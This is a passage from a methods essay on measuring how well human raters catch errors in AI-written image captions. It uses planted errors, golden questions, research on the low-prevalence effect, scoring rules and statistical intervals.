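In an invented example, a model makes 100 errors, half of them easy to catch and half hard. Annotators find all 50 easy errors but only 20 of the hard ones, so the set of natural errors contains 70. An ordinary rater catches 80% of easy errors and 20% of hard ones, whether or not the annotators found them. The rater's true recall is 50%, but on the natural set it is 44 out of 70, or 63%. Planted errors exactly as hard as those in the natural set would produce the same overestimate.

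Wang and colleagues took some care to find the difficult errors. Annotators cross-checked each other's work, and the researchers sent back any batch that did not reach 97% in the final check. To encourage thorough checking, they also paid 17 yuan for a caption with errors and 12 for an accurate one. The higher rate may also have encouraged annotators to report doubtful errors, which lower a detector's recall when it leaves them unmarked. Errors that the annotators missed would have the opposite effect if they were also harder for the models, because including them would have made the gap larger.

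The annotations in SHEEP, the dataset that Mickus and colleagues built, suggest that a set of marked errors can depend heavily on who annotates it. In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) examined the SHEEP data used in a hallucination-detection competition and found that 80% to 86% of the characters marked as hallucinated, depending on the language, had been marked by only one of the three annotators.

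Some annotators marked only the wrong word, and others included the correct description around it. They also disagreed about statements that are true but hard to verify, such as a correct guess at where a photograph was taken. Ehsan and colleagues do not separate these disagreements from oversights, so their result doesn't show that annotators miss four errors out of five. If some of the marks made by only one annotator were real errors that the other two overlooked, a fourth annotator would probably have found more.

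This kind of selection also affects the code-review result. The natural bugs were ones that a rater had already caught, so the planted bugs may have been harder to catch than those but no harder than the average bug.

### Planted threats at airport checkpoints

Airports test their security screeners with planted items, and researchers have asked screeners whether those items look real. Many X-ray machines add a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's belongings, a practice called threat image projection. Airports identify poor performers by the share of these threats each screener detects. Under European rules, many airports send screeners who fall below a minimum for further training, and those screeners may not return to work until they pass a test.

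In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger first interviewed nine screeners about how they recognized projected threats as fake. Five had seen threats in impossible positions, such as one that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or at an angle that did not fit the other items. Four described images that were technically sound but made no sense, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it.

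The researchers then took 600 projected images from 14 machines at a European airport, half from winter and half from summer. The airport's screeners had detected 88% of projected threats in their normal work. To have enough misses to study, the researchers made them a quarter of the sample, then corrected the results for the oversampling.

A new group of 51 screeners from the same airport rated the images. They received an hour of instruction on the possible flaws and could press a button to frame the threat in red if they were unsure where it was. At least 12 screeners rated each image on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted a flaw as present if the rounded average was 5 or more.

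By this measure, 24% of the images showed a visible flaw in how the system had inserted the threat (an "artifact"), 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, and 34% had one or both problems. That last share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray, such as shoes and jackets, and 8% for threats in bags.

Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overstates how many real threats screeners would detect, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They did not test this directly, since they had no set of real threats to compare, but they found that scenarios in bags tended to look more realistic for the kinds of threat that screeners missed more often, with a modest correlation of 0.29.

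The unrealistic images could have raised the hit rate by about six percentage points at most. Even if screeners had caught every one of the 34% of images with a problem, they would still have needed to catch about 82% of the others to reach the overall rate of 88%. The bias could be larger if real threats are harder to see than even the realistic projections.

Riz à Porta and colleagues consider the hit rate suitable for comparing screeners, and cite earlier research in which screeners who did better on projected threats also did better on a certification test. The ranking of models in *DetailVerifyBench* agrees with this. In both cases, planted items are better for ranking performance than for estimating how much is missed.

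Their recommendations also apply to captions. They suggest projecting more threats into bags, especially cluttered ones, but keeping some on loose items so that screeners still pay attention to the trays. Someone planting errors in captions could likewise choose busy pictures more often but still include some simple ones. They also describe systems that combine threats and bags in advance, so that someone can check each image before a screener sees it.

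The study also shows a limit of asking people what looks planted. Screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so they may not know what one looks like on an X-ray. Raters are shown natural errors all the time, but they can compare planted errors only with the natural ones they have noticed.

### Testing planted errors before using them

Some checks need no human raters. Researchers who use a text-only model, as in the *DetailVerifyBench* filter, should also run it on clean captions to measure how often it raises false alarms. They should then run it on captions with natural errors, since some of these contradict the rest of the text. If the model finds 10% of the natural errors, it should find about 10% of the errors in a good planted set. Removing every planted error that can be found from the text alone, but leaving in such natural errors, could make the planted set too hard.

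Another check is to train a classifier to tell edited captions from unedited ones, as Shekhar and colleagues did. An edit can leave traces in style even when the new statement is plausible, for example if one model wrote the caption and another supplied the changed phrase. The classifier must be tested on captions of pictures left out of training. If half of 400 such captions are edited, guessing will give about 50% accuracy, and a score above about 55% would suggest that the edits leave detectable traces. Raters who see many test items might learn to spot these traces too.

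One remedy is to have the same model or person that planted the errors also edit the clean controls, replacing one true phrase with another, such as "two people" with "a couple of people". Neither a classifier nor a rater can then find the errors by looking for signs of editing. A classifier score near 50% still doesn't prove that there are no traces, since a better classifier might find some.

Researchers should also match planted errors to natural ones by type and position. In Saito and colleagues' data, wrong attributes, such as colour, were the most common type of error for many models. Errors were most common in the second to fourth sentences of a caption, and rarer in the first sentence and after the sixth. Natural errors also varied with the kind of picture in *DetailVerifyBench*, where misread text dominated in screenshots and charts, and spatial errors dominated in film frames and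 posters. Posters had about 2.9 errors per caption and nature photographs about 0.35, so a test with one error in every caption would be unrealistic for both. However, matching type and position does not guarantee the same difficulty, as the gaps within each error type show.

If planted errors keep failing these checks, a researcher can get a model to make the errors itself. Belikova and Rykov call datasets of this kind semi-natural. In one of their examples, PsiloQA, a model answers questions without the information it needs, so it makes unsupported claims. With pictures, a researcher could give the captioning model a blurred copy and show raters the sharp one. Somebody would still have to find the errors, and too many of them would be the kind that blurring causes, such as misread signs.

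The most direct check is to measure how many natural errors the same raters catch, using errors that experts have found by slow review. The experts should review a random sample of the outputs that raters have already labelled, including those the raters accepted, without seeing the labels. Like the people who check clean captions, the experts need extra time and should work separately at first. They also need full-size images, the data behind each chart, and video they can replay. If 6.5% of sentences contain errors, as with GPT-5, they would have to check about 1,500 sentences to collect 100 errors.

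Suppose raters caught 60 of 100 planted errors and 40 of the 100 natural ones. The difference of 20 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the planted errors would almost certainly be too easy to catch. The true difference might be even larger, because the experts will have missed some natural errors, and ordinary raters probably missed most of those too.

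## How planted items are mixed into the raters' work

Planted errors, even realistic ones, measure raters' ordinary recall only if raters check the test captions no more carefully than other captions. Test designers therefore have to decide where the test captions come from, where they go in the queue, how many contain errors, and what raters learn about them.

### Keeping test captions inconspicuous

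Test captions should come from the same captioning model and the same kinds of pictures as the rest of the batch, and raters should see them in the same tool with the same instructions. If ordinary captions are 200 words long and test captions are one sentence, raters will soon learn to tell them apart. The clean controls need the same checking and editing as the captions with planted errors, so that raters can't use traces of editing to find the errors.

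The test captions should appear at random positions, in a different order for each rater. If every tenth caption is a test, a rater may notice the pattern. If all the tests come early in a session, they only measure how raters perform before they tire. In the face-labelling experiments by Hettiachchi and colleagues, quality fell as workers completed more tasks if they had no test items or had them only at the start, but it held steady when the tests continued throughout.

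A project also needs enough test captions to avoid showing a rater the same one twice, because raters can come to recognise repeats. If a rater is due to see 50 and the project has only 40, at least ten will be repeats. A rater also should not see the same picture with two different captions. Someone who has already read that two people are sitting at the café table will be quicker to question "three people".

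The number of errors to plant in one caption depends on the captioning model. In Saito and colleagues' data, GPT-5's captions averaged 4.5 labelled sentences, about 0.3 of them false, while ShareGPT's averaged 8.8, about 2.3 of them false. A single planted error therefore suits captions like GPT-5's, most of which contain no error or one, but a test based on ShareGPT's captions should include some captions with several planted errors.

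Planting several errors in one caption also saves money, because a rater can be tested on all of them while reading one text. But the results are not independent, because a rater who finds one error may search harder for others, or may decide that the caption is bad and stop reading. If the tool only lets raters accept or reject whole captions, a rejection also doesn't show how many of the errors they noticed. For a strong captioner, one error per caption is the simplest choice.

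### Golden questions for preference labels

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies test items in preference annotation, where a rater reads two answers to a prompt and chooses the better one. It covers only text, but companies use this kind of label to train reward models.

They start from a standard model in economics, in which a company pays a worker whose effort it cannot see. The rater chooses an effort level, θ. In one version of the model, θ is the share of items the rater actually judges, and the rater guesses on the rest. The company estimates θ from the rater's answers to n golden questions. It pays every rater a base wage and adds a bonus if the estimate passes a cut-off. The rater then chooses the θ that best balances expected pay against the burden of working harder.

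If a rater's effort stayed fixed above the cut-off, the chance of losing the bonus through bad luck would shrink exponentially as n grew. Liu and colleagues prove that when raters respond to the incentive, this chance shrinks only about as fast as

1 / √(n log n).

This is because a rater who works at a level far above the cut-off is almost certain to pass a long test, and so can reduce their effort with little risk. As the test gets longer, the rater's best level moves down towards the cut-off, where luck still affects whether they pass. By this formula, going from 10 golden questions to 100 reduces the chance of an unlucky failure by a factor of only about 4.5.

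Liu and colleagues use the model to derive two criteria for golden questions. The answers should be certain, because otherwise a rater who gives a "wrong" answer may just hold a different opinion. The questions should also have the same format and distribution as the ordinary items, so that raters cannot recognize them and make an effort only on those. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions.

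To find questions whose answers were certain, they used an existing reward model to estimate the probability that people would prefer one response to the other, and kept the questions with probabilities closest to 0 or 1. They checked the method on six sets of preference labels. On most sets, the model's predictions matched more than 90% of the labels for the tenth of items with estimates closest to 0 or 1. They suggest having experts then review the selected questions.

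To compare two kinds of test question, researchers asked 90 people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to pick the safer of two answers in each of nine tasks. Two of the nine were tests. For 45 people, these were golden questions that looked like the other tasks. The other 45 received the same two questions with an added instruction, such as "Please select Response 1 to receive the bonus." Everyone knew that a bonus worth half the base payment depended on an attention check.

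Liu and colleagues then compared people's scores on the seven remaining tasks, which also had fairly clear answers. Among people given the inconspicuous golden questions, those who got both right scored 92.2% on the other tasks, and those who got at least one wrong scored 81.1%. Among people given the obvious instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The golden questions thus separated better raters from worse ones by 11 percentage points, and the obvious instructions did so by 7.

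This weakly supports the advice to make test items look ordinary. With seven tasks, one answer changes a person's score by 14 points, so a four-point difference between two groups of 45 could easily be chance. The comparison is also about which raters the questions identify. It doesn't show that inconspicuous questions make people work more carefully, though Liu and colleagues suggest they may.

### Certain answers and easy questions

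Both golden questions in the experiment were probably easy, since a reward model assigned the preferred answer a probability above 0.9999. A rater who gets such a question wrong was probably not paying attention, but one who gets it right may still miss subtle errors. The economic model has the same limit because θ stands for effort, and a rater can put full effort into every caption and still not notice that a crowd of twelve is described as eleven.

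Errors in captions, however, can be hard to notice even when they are indisputable. If a sign reads "Café Roma" and the caption reads "Café Rosa", many raters may miss the error, though nobody will dispute it once it is pointed out. This is less likely to happen when raters choose between two answers, because they already know what to compare.

A team can use separate groups to test whether a planted error is beyond dispute and how hard it is to find. Checkers are told where the error is and decide whether anyone could reasonably dispute it. Pilot raters are not told, so their results show how hard it is to find. An error that every checker confirms but most pilot raters miss belongs in the test. Choosing items by a model's confidence, or by how often raters agree on them, would tend to exclude such errors.

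Including some easy errors and reporting them separately helps show whether a rater is paying attention. Suppose one rater catches 19 of 20 easy errors and 8 of 20 hard ones, while another catches 12 easy and 7 hard. The first is clearly paying attention and may need more time, a better zoom function or training. The second is missing errors that almost anyone would see, so the low score on hard errors may also reflect inattention. Overall recall, 27 of 40 for the first and 19 of 40 for the second, would hide this difference.

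### People miss more when targets are rare

The number of planted errors matters because people search differently when they expect to find little. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that used an artificial baggage-screening task. When the researchers reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

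Later experiments found the low-prevalence effect with letters, road hazards, mammograms and skin lesions. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of displays or fewer, and radiologists can miss up to 30%. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe miss rates that rise from 10% to 30–40% when researchers change only how often targets appear.

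They also describe a leading explanation, in which people apply one threshold for how long to search before deciding there is no target and another for how much evidence they need before calling something a target. By this account, a rater who rarely finds errors would spend less time on each caption and accept more doubtful statements. Another explanation is boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attribute most of the misses to mind wandering.

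If people miss targets because targets are rare, planting more of them could help people find the real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 students who searched for a letter T among L shapes. In the control block, 10% of 250 displays contained a T, and the students got no feedback on their answers. In another block, about half of the students saw 50 extra displays mixed at random among the 250. Each extra display contained a T, and a red circle marked it after the student answered. The extra displays raised the share with a T from 10% to 25%.

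The students found more of the ordinary targets in the block with extra displays. A second group also improved. Their 50 extra displays came in one burst, and only half contained a T. Across both groups, people took about 3.0 seconds to decide that no target was present, compared with 2.8 in the control block. A further experiment suggested that the extra targets helped because they made targets seem more common, not just because of the feedback.

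Planted errors can raise the same rater recall they are supposed to measure. If a team measures recall in a special session where half of the captions contain an error, then applies the figure to ordinary work with far fewer errors, the figure will probably be too high. If the team always mixes the same small share of planted errors into ordinary work, any improvement in recall also applies to the natural errors in that work, so the figure is right for those labels and the labels are better.

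The benefit may not be large. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image, though a second reader is a demanding standard of comparison. False alarms may also rise. In earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, bursts of frequent targets with feedback were the only one of seven remedies that helped people find rare targets, but they also made people report more targets that were not there. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase. A team that adds planted errors should therefore check whether f changes along with r.

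### How planted errors change the base rate

Errors in captions are far more common than the targets in some real searches. Screening finds breast cancer in only three or four of every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In the data of Saito and colleagues, 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences and 26.6% of ShareGPT's contain errors. If errors occurred independently, about 26% of GPT-5's captions and 93% of ShareGPT's would contain at least one. Errors may cluster in difficult pictures, which would make both shares smaller.

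Suppose a team replaces a share s of the ordinary captions with test captions, and a share q of the test captions contain a planted error. If p is the share of ordinary captions with an error, the share that raters see is

(1 − s) × p + s × q.

The table applies this to two designs, with one error in each planted caption. In the light design, 10% of captions are tests, and half of those are clean controls. In the heavy design, half of the captions are tests, and every test contains an error.

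| Captions from | Design | Sentences with an error | Captions with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No tests | 6.5% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | Light | 7.0% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | Heavy | 14.4% | 63% |
| ShareGPT | No tests | 26.6% | 93% |
| ShareGPT | Light | 24.5% | 89% |
| ShareGPT | Heavy | 19.0% | 97% |

The light design hardly changes what raters see. The heavy design more than doubles the share of GPT-5's captions that contain an error, so raters could come to expect one in almost every caption. With ShareGPT's captions, the heavy design lowers the share of false sentences, because a test caption with one error is cleaner than an ordinary one.

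Setting q equal to p leaves the share of captions with errors unchanged. For GPT-5, this means planting an error in about 26 of every 100 test captions, so a team would need roughly 380 test captions to get 100 planted errors. Keeping s small and collecting the results over a longer period takes less work.

The mix of planted error types also matters. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two different letters, the extra displays helped them find each letter in proportion to how often it appeared in those displays. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people searching for several targets got better at finding each one the more common it was. If a team plants mostly wrong counts, raters may start to count everything and pay less attention to signs and colours. Their measured recall will then be too high for counts, and their labels may get worse for everything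 else.

### Feedback after a miss

Most test items stay hidden, but a team can also show a rater the correct answer right after a test. Hettiachchi and colleagues call this visible gold. They tried it on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk with 140 photographs of 1 to 14 faces each. After a worker submitted the boxes they drew around the faces in a test photograph, the tool showed the correct boxes and the number of missed faces.

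The score, from 0 to 100, measured how closely the workers' boxes overlapped with the correct ones, with 0 for a missed face. It therefore reflects both how many of the faces workers found and how carefully they drew the boxes.

| Condition | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No test items | 73.7 |
| Visible gold at the start only | 75.5 |
| Visible gold at regular intervals | 75.5 |
| Visible gold often at first, then rarely | 75.7 |
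| Regular visible gold with a bonus instead of a warning | 74.7 |
| Improved version | 79.3 |

In the improved version, workers saw a running score, could earn bonuses at two levels, and received another test as soon as they failed one. The researchers blocked workers who failed three tests in a row and had a low average. Most of the improvement came from photographs with many faces, where workers had done worst before, so similar measures may also help raters who have to check a 770-word caption.

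Some of the gain may have come from a change in who did the work. Hettiachchi and colleagues report that many workers left after a few tasks when they faced visible gold, and the improved version also removed some people. If weaker workers were more likely to leave or be removed, the average would rise even if nobody improved.

Visible gold is better suited to training raters than to measuring their usual recall. Once the tool reveals an error, the team can't use that item to test the same rater again. Feedback also teaches raters what to look for, so their recall may change during the test. If raters receive feedback only on planted errors, they may conclude that errors are more common than they are.

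Feedback on every item can have the opposite effect, because it keeps confirming that most items contain no target. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, had 803 users of an online labelling app judge whether images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. With feedback on every image, people missed more melanomas when 20% of the images showed one than when 50% did. Without feedback, they missed slightly fewer at 20%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Feedback also affected the next block of 80 images, in which people were more willing to report melanoma if it had been common in the previous block and less willing if it had been rare.

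This makes it harder to say how strongly rarity affects caption raters, who normally receive no feedback because nobody knows the right answers. Caruso and colleagues describe a comparison of two similar baggage experiments in which the low-prevalence effect was stronger with feedback, and studies of road hazards and blood cells in which the effect appeared only with feedback. But the students in Becker and colleagues' control block also had no feedback, and they still did better when targets became more common. A team can measure the effect of rarity by giving randomly chosen groups of raters different shares of planted errors and comparing their recall.

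A team can use separate items for training and measurement. Before they start, raters practise on captions that are marked as tests. Some of these are controls with no errors, so raters also learn when to leave a statement alone. The captions that count towards recall are not identified as tests until the end of the batch, when raters can see what they missed. The team then retires those captions.

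Feedback to raters should be truthful. Some researchers have reduced the low-prevalence effect by telling people they had missed targets when they had not. In a mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. Raters who received such feedback would probably mark more correct statements as false, and giving them false feedback would be hard to defend if their pay depended on the scores.

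### Telling raters and using the results for pay

Raters can know that a test exists without knowing which items belong to it. Before raters accept the work, a team can tell them that a small share of captions contain deliberate errors, what the results are for, and that test captions pay the same as any others. Liu and colleagues similarly told their participants that the attention check looked similar to the other questions. Such a notice may make raters more careful, but if it applies to all of their work, it should affect how they catch planted and natural errors alike.

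A short test is a poor basis for deciding an individual rater's pay. If raters earned a bonus for catching at least five of ten planted errors, a rater with a true recall of 60% would miss the bonus about 17% of the time by chance, while one with a true recall of 40% would earn it about 37% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also analyse a payment that rises with the rater's average score and has no cut-off. An unlucky miss then costs a rater a little money instead of the whole bonus. In their model, the company's loss from being unable to see effort also shrinks faster than with a cut-off as the number of questions grows. But a cut-off gives the company clearer control over the minimum effort.

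Any payment should reward catches and penalize false alarms, or raters will earn most by marking everything doubtful. It should also allow for difficulty, since captions for posters full of small text are harder to check than captions for landscapes. Raters also need a way to challenge the answer key. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that workers can report a faulty test item only if they can see which items are tests, which is another reason to reveal hidden items after the batch.

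A flat rate per caption for the ordinary work rewards raters who skim, because they finish more captions in an hour. Matching pay to effort does not always help. When Hettiachchi and colleagues paid in proportion to the number of faces in each photograph, the mean score fell from 73.7 to 69.1, and workers did the best-paid photographs first.

A low score need not lead to a penalty. Saito and colleagues checked their annotators' work after every batch of about 200 images and had them relabel any batch that was not good enough. Relabeling corrects the labels, which a smaller bonus would not do.

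### Keeping test captions out of the training data

After the test, the team has to remove the test captions from the labeled data before anyone uses it to train a reward model. If 50 of 1,000 captions contain a planted error and raters miss 40% of those errors, the test will add 20 false captions labeled "correct" to the dataset. Even the planted errors that raters caught would train the reward model on mistakes that the captioning model may never make.

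Each test caption needs an identifier that the team's software can read but raters cannot see. The software should use it to remove captions with planted errors before anyone calculates the captioning model's error rate, since the model did not make those errors. It should also remove the clean controls, which are corrected captions. A team may show one control to dozens of raters, and counting all their labels would give that caption far more weight than an ordinary one.

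## How a catch rate is scored and estimated

After raters finish the test captions, the team compares their marks with the answer key. The measured recall depends on what the team counts as a catch.

### What counts as a catch

A team can count a catch when the rater rejects the whole caption, marks the sentence that contains the error, marks a phrase that overlaps the planted one, or names the error. Suppose a caption reads "Three people sit at a table outside a café. A red bicycle leans against the wall." The photograph shows two people, and the answer key lists the phrase "three people". Four raters reject the caption, each for a different reason:

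| Rater's response | Caption rejected | Sentence marked | Phrase overlapped | Error named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks "red", writes "orange" | Catch | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Marks "outside", writes "inside" | Catch | Catch | Miss | Miss |
| Marks "people sit", writes "they are standing" | Catch | Catch | Catch | Miss |
| Marks "three", writes "two" | Catch | Catch | Catch | Catch |

These four responses give a recall of 100%, 75%, 50% or 25%, depending on the rule. Only the last rater noticed the false count. The score under the overlap rule also depends on how the team wrote the key. If the key listed only "three", the response that marked "people sit" would count as a miss under that rule too.

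In studies of AI detectors, the matching rule can change the score considerably. The best video model tested by Nakada and colleagues scored 30.1% when its marks had to match the annotators' exactly, and 45.6% when an overlap of one token was enough. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) requires exact boundaries and acknowledges that this cannot distinguish marks that are slightly too long or short from errors that nobody marked. Exact matching is a poor rule for measuring recall, because a rater who marks "three people" where the key has "three" has found the error.

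*Enoki* (2026) reports that annotators frequently mark a whole phrase when only part of it is false. Belikova and Rykov looked at 376 cases, all in text-only answers, in which one person's marks lay entirely inside the wider area that other annotators had marked. These marks scored an average of 0.03 under exact matching, 0.61 for character overlap, and 1.00 under a rule that accepts any mark inside the wider area. The last rule is easy to satisfy, since marking a single character in each hallucinated phrase also earns a perfect score.

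Overlap has the opposite weakness, because a rater who marks the entire caption gets credit for every error in it. Asking raters for a short correction solves this. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) counts any overlap as finding the error, and separately checks whether the proposed correction matches the true fact. The check is automatic and compares the two texts after removing trivial differences. When the raters are human, a person should judge the corrections, because "a couple of people" correctly replaces "three people" even if the answer key has "two people".

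Asking raters to pick an error type from a list is less reliable. Under the instructions that Mickus and colleagues gave their annotators, calling a van a bus is a "mischaracterization", but mentioning a bus when there is none is an "invention". A rater who sees the word "bus" and a picture of a van could reasonably choose either, so a rater who picks the wrong type may still have noticed the error. Their annotators often confused these two types. On model outputs that an AI judge had preselected, the average overlap between two annotators' marks was 0.42, but it fell to 0.31 when the types also had to match.

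Some rating tools also allow an answer that is neither a catch nor a miss, such as the "unknown" label that Saito and colleagues gave annotators. Suppose raters label 54 of 90 sentences with planted errors "incorrect", 9 "unknown" and 27 "correct". Recall is 60% if "unknown" counts as a miss and 70% if it counts as a catch. If someone reviews every "unknown" sentence in ordinary work, 70% is the share of errors that are caught or sent for review. If the team treats "unknown" as acceptable, 60% is the right figure.

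A team that stores each rater's marked phrase and correction can apply any of these rules later. To measure what raters notice, the best rule is to count an error as caught when the rater's mark overlaps it and a person judges the correction to be right. If the reward model will be trained only on whether raters accepted or rejected each caption, the team should also report the rejection rate.

Scoring planted errors and clean captions separately is also better than combining them in one score. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition in which AI systems marked hallucinations in the SHEEP data. The organisers scored each system's marks for overlap with the annotators' marks, for correlation with how many annotators had marked each character, and for the same correlation by error type. The best systems averaged 0.51, 0.58 and 0.46 respectively.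 A system that marked nothing in a clean answer received full credit for that answer, so these averages mix finding errors with leaving correct text alone. Reporting recall and the false-alarm rate separately for raters avoids this problem.

### How many planted errors a team needs

If raters catch 54 of 90 planted errors, the estimated recall is 60%. Another 90 errors of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure, so the team should also report an interval. A good choice is the Wilson interval:

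[r̂ + z²/2n ± z√(r̂(1 − r̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

Here r̂ is the measured recall, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 54 catches out of 90, the interval runs from about 50% to 70%. If the team repeated the test many times with new errors, about 95% of the intervals would contain the raters' true recall on errors of that kind. The interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that planted errors are easier or harder to catch than natural ones.

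The more familiar interval, r̂ ± z√(r̂(1 − r̂)/n), works badly in small tests. If a rater catches ten errors out of ten, its width is zero, as if ten results had proved that the rater never misses anything. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 72% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the familiar interval for this reason when testing AI models on small datasets, and finds that Wilson intervals perform well. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the familiar formula for large samples.)

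For larger tests, a team can estimate the number of planted errors it needs from

n ≈ z² r(1 − r) / h²,

where h is the margin of error. With a recall near 60%, a margin of five percentage points takes about 370 planted errors, and a margin of ten points takes about 90. Halving the margin always takes four times as many errors. For comparison, ViCrit's whole test set has 607 planted errors, so a margin of five points would use more than half of it.

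### The square-root rule for control questions

A well-known rule in crowdsourcing gives much smaller numbers. If a worker answers ℓ questions, about √ℓ of them should be control (gold) questions, or about ten in 100.

The rule comes from Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, who studied workers estimating quantities such as prices. In their simplest model, each answer is the true value plus the worker's personal bias plus random noise. The requester estimates each worker's bias from k control questions, subtracts it from the worker's other answers, and averages the corrected answers to each ordinary question. The expected squared error of that average is

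(σ² / a) × (1 + 1/k),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and a is the number of workers who answer each ordinary question. More control questions make the second factor smaller, because the requester knows each worker's bias better. But they also leave fewer answers for the ordinary questions, so a falls in proportion to ℓ − k. The error is smallest when k is close to √ℓ. If workers also differ in how noisy their answers are, the best number rises to about √(3ℓ).

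The square-root rule minimises the error in the combined answers to ordinary questions, but it is not designed to measure any one rater precisely. A rater who catches six of ten planted errors has a Wilson interval from about 31% to 83%, which hardly distinguishes a poor rater from an excellent one. Under the rule, one rater would have to check about 137,000 captions to see 370 planted errors. A team can collect 370 results much sooner, since 37 raters need only ten planted errors each.

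Liu, Steyvers and Ihler also analyse a method that needs even fewer control questions. It estimates workers' biases and the true answers together, using how each worker's ordinary answers compare with other people's as well as their answers to control questions. If each worker answers ℓ questions and there are n ordinary questions in total, the best number of control questions per worker is about ℓ/√n. For example, it is about two when each worker answers 100 questions and there are 2,500 in total. However, the method needs the right model of how workers make mistakes. In a simulation with a model that wrongly assumed workers had no bias, the best number of control questions rose to almost half of each worker's questions, and the method did worse than scoring workers on the control questions alone.

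One of their real datasets shows why some control questions remain necessary. They asked 155 students to guess the prices of 80 household items, and the students tended to guess too low. Comparing the students with one another could not have revealed this shared bias.

### Raters with only a few results

A team may still need an estimate for each rater, for example to decide who needs training. Judging each rater only on their own results exaggerates the differences between raters who have seen few planted errors. Using the team's average for everyone hides real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each rater's score towards the average, and moves it further when the rater has fewer results:

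pooled recall = (s × team recall + catches) / (s + planted errors seen).

The number s sets how much weight the team's average recall gets in a rater's pooled estimate, which is calculated as if the rater had already seen s other planted errors and caught the average share of them. Suppose the team's average recall is 60% and s is 20. A rater who caught 2 of 5 errors gets a pooled estimate of 56%, and one who caught 40 of 100 gets 43%. Both caught 40%, but the first rater's estimate stays closer to the team average because five results are weak evidence that a rater is below average.

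The team can estimate s from how much raters' scores differ. If the scores differ no more than chance would explain, s should be large. The formula follows from assuming that raters' true recalls have a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. With a mean of 60%, s = 20 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points between raters.

Raters can differ more than that. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) tests ways of choosing crowd workers in a simulation with 31 workers and ten control questions. The simulation draws the workers' reliability from a beta distribution with a mean of 53% and an s of only 4.3, so pooling would move their scores much less. The paper's selection method penalises workers whose estimated reliability is uncertain, and all the methods it compares made better choices with more control questions.

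Pooling makes sense only among raters who do similar work. Experienced chart checkers and people who started on video last week, for example, should have separate averages. Pooling also gives an excellent rater with few results a score that is too low, so a pooled estimate based on few results is a reason to collect more before deciding anything about the rater.

### False alarms and the willingness to mark errors

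Clean controls provide the false-alarm rate, f. If a rater checks 100 clean captions with ten statements each and wrongly marks 20 statements, f is 2%. If false alarms occur independently, about 18% of the captions will contain at least one. A team therefore has to state whether it counts statements or captions, and use the same unit for recall.

False alarms can inflate recall when raters only accept or reject whole captions. Suppose a rater notices 60% of planted errors, and would reject 18% of the other captions anyway because of a false alarm. The rater will reject about 67% of the captions with planted errors. If false alarms are equally common in both kinds of caption, the team can recover the share the rater noticed with

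(H − F) / (1 − F),

where H is the share of planted captions rejected and F is the share of clean captions rejected. Here, (0.67 − 0.18) / 0.82 gives 60% again.

Even when raters mark exact phrases, recall depends partly on how willing they are to mark something doubtful. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates this willingness from the ability to tell true statements from false ones. It treats each judgement as based on an inner sense of how wrong the statement seems. The rater marks a statement if that sense passes a threshold. If the sense varies according to a normal distribution, with the same spread for true and false statements, then

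d′ = z(r) − z(f) and c = −½[z(r) + z(f)].

Here, z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(2%) is about −2.05. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the rater separates false statements from true ones. The criterion, c, is higher for raters who are more reluctant to mark errors. Three invented raters show the difference:

| Rater | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
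|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 60% | 2% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Finn | 80% | 7% | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gita | 80% | 2% | 2.9 | 0.6 |

Finn has a higher recall than Eva because he marks more sentences, not because he is better at telling false statements from true ones. Among 1,000 sentences, 65 of them false, he catches 13 more errors than Eva but wrongly marks about 47 more correct sentences. Gita catches as many errors as Finn but wrongly marks no larger a share of the correct sentences than Eva does.

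If Eva's team cares more about missed errors than false alarms, it can ask her to mark anything she doubts, which might bring her results closer to Finn's. To match Gita, she would need to get better at recognising errors, perhaps with training, a zoom function or more time. If r and f both rise between two batches while d′ stays the same, raters have become more willing to mark something as an error but no better at recognising errors.

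Signal detection theory fits a search task imperfectly. A rater who never looked at the sign has no sense of whether "Café Rosa" is right, so lowering their threshold will produce guesses instead of catches. A team should therefore report d′ alongside r and f. The formula also fails when either rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of catches and false alarms, and 1 to the total number of items behind each rate.

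### Balanced tests and the natural mix of errors

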